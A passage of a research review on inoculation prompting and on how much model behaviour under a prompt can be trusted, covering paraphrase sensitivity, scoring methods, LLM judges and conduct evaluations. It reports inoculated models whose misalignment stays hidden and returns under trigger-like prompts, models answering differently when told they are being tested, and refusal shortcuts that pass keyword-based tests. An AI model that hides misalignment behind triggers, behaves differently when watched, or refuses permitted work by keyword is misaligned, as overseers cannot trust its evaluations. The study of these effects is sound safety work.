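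Conditionalisation therefore probably explains part of the improvement over training with no prefix. It doesn't easily explain why a descriptive prefix works better than an irrelevant one that is equally fixed. Riché and Warncke believe that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds, although they couldn't measure its share. They also suspect that inoculation is itself a selective kind of conditionalisation, in which the prefix's meaning helps the model tie the unwanted trait to the prefix without tying the wanted one to it. If so, the prefix's meaning would determine which traits it controls.

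### Putting the prefix back

One way to separate the explanations is to restore the prefix at test time. If training had only made the behaviour conditional on the prefix, the behaviour should return in full. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 study of three models with 6.9 billion parameters, reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from between 6.6% and 7.3% to between 0.2% and 0.3% when the prefix was absent at test time. Some protection remained even when the prefix was present. Prefixes that asked for bad behaviour also reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prefixes did. These results are the best evidence that conditionalisation isn't the whole explanation.

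Wichers and colleagues had already found mixed results with a similar test. When asked for mean replies, the model they had inoculated on Reddit data was less abusive than one trained without inoculation. But inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when asked for it.

Other work shows that much of the behaviour does return, often under prompts that don't ask for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against insecure code, a Hitler persona and obvious lies. The models behaved well on standard questions, but the training prefix brought the misalignment back. So did harmless prompts of a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models (MacDiarmid et al.,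 2025). That kind of training probably uses a model's own answers and includes written-out reasoning, so Dubiński's team tested both conditions. Each generally reduced conditional misalignment without eliminating it.

An irrelevant prefix can also come to trigger the behaviour a model was trained on. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment rather than removing it*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a model trained on harmful examples prefixed with the sentence "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." Four sentences that were not in the training data triggered misaligned answers just as strongly, while the untrained model gave no misaligned answers with any of them. The model had evidently learned to respond to something broader than the exact sentence. Irrelevant prefixes are therefore an imperfect control, because they can hide a behaviour as well as fail to prevent it.

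It is harder to say what the switch responds to. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained a made-up token. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the effect varied widely in strength between runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares ways to predict which prompts will bring a behaviour back. Similarity between the model's internal states under two prompts was a better predictor than similarity in the prompts' wording, or in their meaning as measured by a separate text model. A prompt and its negation could produce similar internal states even though a person would read them as opposites. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

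The meaning of a training prefix can limit how far a behaviour spreads, even if the model later fails to distinguish that prefix from its opposite. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) traces both the leakage and the loss of wanted traits to putting one fixed prefix on every example. Its proposed method keeps the prefix on doubtful examples and trains on known-safe ones under a range of other prompts, including neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour and direct negations of the prefix. This significantly reduced leakage and preserved more of the wanted trait, even when safe examples made up only 5% of the data before the researchers repeated them to reach 25%. With a single fixed prefix, the training data contains no example that would teach the model to treat an instruction differently from its negation.

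## How far can behaviour under a prompt be trusted?

A prompt looks like a request, so a good result can persuade users that the model understood it. Webson and Pavlick call this an "illusion of instruction following" and warn that it can be worse than having no instructions. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to flag emails, using a template that asks whether the customer is complaining. Later, someone edits the template to ask whether the customer wants a refund. If the model has learned to flag complaints regardless of what the template asks, it will continue to do so, and nobody may notice for some time. A model with a classifier head has no template to edit, so the company would know that it needed new training data.

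Webson and Pavlick overstate the problem when they write that even the largest models don't actually follow instructions, since T0++ clearly benefited from correct instructions at zero shots. But the warning doesn't depend on that claim, because users of a model that follows most instructions have even more reason to assume that it is following the rest.

### Three inferences from one good score

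Good performance under one prompt doesn't establish that a model will do as well when the prompt is reworded, stop doing the task when told to do something else, or do the task on unusual inputs. A model can fail at any one of these and still do the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

Leidinger and colleagues replaced "may" with "might" in prompts, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Experiments like this bear on the inference about rewording.

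Misleading templates can test whether a model will stop doing one task when told to do another, especially on items where the two tasks have opposite answers, as in the 2023 study with people. T0++ and the smallest Qwen3.5 model often failed such tests, while the largest Qwen3.5 model usually passed.

Challenge sets test whether a model that performs well on ordinary inputs also performs well on unusual ones. Rewording the prompt on ordinary test data would not have revealed RoBERTa's failure on the misleading HANS pairs.

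A model that ignores its prompt will perform the same however the prompt is reworded. Stable results across paraphrases are therefore evidence of instruction following only if the model's behaviour also changes when the prompt's meaning changes. This is why Webson and Pavlick were suspicious of T0's robustness.

### Early measurements of sensitivity

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of prompts: capitalisation, spacing, separators such as colons, and option numbering. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and on one task the gap reached 76 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. Changing the format could also change which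 model scored higher. In comparisons of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, when one model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

For *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the faulty ones by hand, and added human-written paraphrases for 14 more tasks. The scores and rankings of the 20 models tested varied widely with the wording. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46, so neither word was clearer for both models.

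The most striking examples are weaker evidence than the overall pattern. Falcon-7B scored 81% when asked for a word that does not "contain" a given letter, and 19% when the instruction said "have". Those scores match 21 and 5 out of 26, so the task probably had only 26 items, one for each letter of the alphabet. T0++ ranked first of eleven models on one task under one paraphrase and ninth under another, but Mizrahi and colleagues picked that pair of paraphrases because it produced the most different rankings.

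They recommend averaging scores over paraphrases to compare models in general, and using the score on the best paraphrase to choose a model for one application, where the developer controls the prompt. The developer can't use a best-case score to judge how the model will perform when users write their own instructions.

### The scoring objection

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Sclar and colleagues mainly ranked the permitted answers by probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many tasks. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in another form, and the form depends on the prompt.

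Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. They scored the answers with the usual methods and with a second language model, which saw the correct answer and judged whether the response matched it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% when the options were ranked by probability, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the second model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

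The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. On the MATH benchmark, a carefully built scoring program was already as stable as the judge, which supports the view that crude scoring caused much of the instability elsewhere.

The objection also applies to Webson and Pavlick, who compared only the two target words. It matters less for their fine-tuned models, because those models learn to use the words in training. It also doesn't easily explain why T0++ did so well under a question about grammar, because random scoring errors would pull accuracy towards 50%.

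A related explanation is that many studies used prompts that barely state the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that gave clear instructions and listed the possible labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across minimal prompts but by only 2 or 3 across clear ones. Text classification results were mixed, and on one news dataset every model did worse with the clear instructions. Adding two solved examples per class helped most consistently.

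Using a language model to score answers introduces another prompt, the one that instructs the judge. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when nothing in the prompt changes, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated each instruction and subtracted that noise:

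$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on a repeat}$$

When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 99.2% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 77.2% of the time when it was reworded, a change ($\Delta$) of −22 points. Across the judges whose answers were stable on repeats, agreement fell by an average of 18 points for coherence, 6 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3 for choosing the more relevant passage.

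These results don't overturn those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare. Human markers also largely agreed with it. The instability is a bigger concern when the judge has no correct answer to compare with.

### Stable averages and changing answers

An average can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond. A question counts even if the verdict differs under only one template, so the changes may be infrequent. Because people did the marking, scoring software can't have caused them.

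*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) helps explain the pattern. In four models, the combination of a particular template with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples, and for more than 70% on Adversarial NLI. A template usually helps with some examples and hurts with others, and much of this cancels out in the average.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording individual problems changed models' results. They reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, using one language model to check that the answer stayed the same and another to score the responses. They tested eight models with up to 34 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 99.2% of the problems under at least one wording but only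 38.2% under every wording.

The low figure is less alarming than it looks, because it counts a problem as failed after a single error in many attempts. Suppose Phi-4 had a 93.4% chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others. With the original and 13 rewordings, the share of problems it solved every time would be

$$0.934^{14} \approx 0.38$$

The paper puts the number of rewordings at roughly 13 in one place and at an average of 20.2 in another, which would give 24%. The 38.2% therefore shows that a correct answer to one wording is weak evidence about the next, but not that rewording lowers Phi-4's average accuracy. The paper's claim that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain is also largely arithmetic, since a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

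Some rewordings do seem to lower the average. Across all models, recasting problems as program specifications made 41.2% of correct answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers right. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, but no person checked the rewordings, and some of these may have changed the problem's meaning. In the paper's example, the original problem gives the thicknesses of several books. The printed part of the reworded version gives none of them, and Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. That reply was correct if the full version also left them out.

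Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, did have people check the changes most likely to damage meaning. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy loss, in points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos and other damage to words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
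| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Six open models | 7.1–9.4 | 0–1.2 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected any model except GPT-5, which might have done better with more reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its standard phrasing may have made the questions easier to read. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though this includes cases where only two closely matched models swapped places.

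For a clearly stated task with sound scoring, then, the average usually survives a paraphrase. The answer to a particular question may not.

### A test with a conflicting instruction

None of these studies of rewording tests whether a model will stop doing one task when told to do another. A test of both rewording and switching tasks needs paraphrases, an irrelevant sentence as a control, and a conflicting instruction on items where the two tasks have opposite answers.

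For the email model, the test could use 100 emails that complain without requesting a refund and 100 that request a refund without complaining. The right answers to "Is the customer complaining?" and "Is the customer asking for a refund?" are then opposite for every email. Each question has 100 yes answers and 100 no answers, so a model that always answers yes scores 50% on both.

The numbers in the next table are invented. The last two columns show the expected results for two imaginary models, one that ignores its prompt and one that follows it. Both can do either task with 90% accuracy. Every figure is the percentage of answers that are correct for the complaint question, whatever the prompt asks.

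| Prompt | Tested model | Ignores the prompt | Follows the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the customer complaining? | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Five paraphrases of that question | 88–91 | 90 | 90 |
| An unrelated sentence | 85 | 90 | 50–90 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | 80 | 90 | 10 |

All three models would score 90% on a single prompt, and the paraphrases don't distinguish them either. The result with the unrelated sentence shows that the tested model hardly needs the instruction, so the 90% is poor evidence that the instruction had an effect. Hardly needing the instruction isn't a fault in itself, since the crowdworkers in 2023 also did well without a relevant one.

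Under the conflicting instruction, the tested model still gives the complaint answer for 80% of the 200 emails (95% interval about 74% to 86%), so it is right about refunds for only 20%. A model that tried to answer the refund question but couldn't recognise refund requests would guess and score about 50%.

We can also estimate how often the new instruction takes effect. Let $f$ be the share of emails on which the model switches to the refund question, and assume that it does either task with 90% accuracy. It then gives the complaint answer 90% of the time when it hasn't switched, and 10% of the time, by mistake, when it has:

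$$0.9(1-f) + 0.1f = 0.8$$

This gives $f = 0.125$, so the model switches on only one email in eight.

This could easily go unnoticed on ordinary test data. Suppose the two questions have the same answer for 70% of the company's emails, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 20% of the rest. Its accuracy on the refund question would be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69%. A developer who saw that score might conclude that refund requests are hard to recognise, when the model is mostly answering a different question.

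### Limits of the test

The test doesn't cover unusual inputs. The model might detect complaints from words such as "disappointed", and it would still score 90% if most of the complaints contained them. Checking for this requires a challenge set of complaints without such words.

A test also needs paraphrases of the conflicting instruction, because a model may obey one wording and ignore another, as the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did.

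A failure could mean that the model didn't use the instruction, or that training made it less likely to do what the instruction asked. Sometimes the developer wants the model to carry on with its task, as it should if the refund question appeared inside a customer's email. The test therefore has to put the conflicting instruction where the model should obey it.

Passing wouldn't prove understanding either. A model that had learned both tasks could use the word "refund" to choose between them. Asking whether the customer is *not* requesting a refund would catch a model that relied on that word alone, but a model that had learned about negation separately might still pass. A behavioural test can rule out particular shortcuts, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

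### Judging conduct from a few prompts

Some evaluations use a model's answers to judge its conduct, such as whether it would deceive someone or choose a harmful action. These evaluations depend on the same three inferences, but they usually have fewer prompts than tests of ability and no agreed correct answer.

The choice of questions can change the result considerably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the original study of emergent misalignment featured eight questions that its researchers had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On those questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect was real in both sets, but the eight questions made it look more common than it was.

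Some evaluations now test whether results depend on the prompt's wording. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports how often models choose a misaligned action, with error bars across eight versions of the prompt. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models what they would deal with first in situations such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. Paraphrasing 262 prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in four models, though the paper notes that this doesn't cover arbitrary rewording. Error bars across paraphrases of one scenario also don't show how much results would vary with a different scenario.

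A model's answers can change even when the scenario stays the same. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) added one sentence before scenarios about starting a war, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This changed the models' judgments and which considerations their answers depended on. The sentence adds information, so it isn't a paraphrase, and people might also answer differently if they knew they were being tested. But a model in ordinary use doesn't get that sentence, so its answers under the test prompt may not match the ones it would give in ordinary use.

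Stable averages are less reassuring in a test of behaviour than in a test of mathematics, because one harmful action can matter more than many good ones. Suppose a model behaves badly under 5% of the ways people might phrase a request. An evaluation with five randomly chosen phrasings would miss this 77% of the time, since $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. The evaluation would need 59 phrasings to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad behaviour at least once.

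The scoring is also less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 10. Rating on a scale with no correct answer resembles the coherence task, where rewording the instruction changed judges' verdicts most. Such evaluations should therefore vary the judge's instruction as well as the model's prompt.

Evaluators can also apply the idea of opposite answers to tests of conduct. If every test scenario that mentions deleting files calls for a refusal, a model can pass by refusing whenever it sees those words. Pairing each scenario with a nearly identical one in which the owner has authorised the deletion would show whether the model's choice depends on the authorisation.
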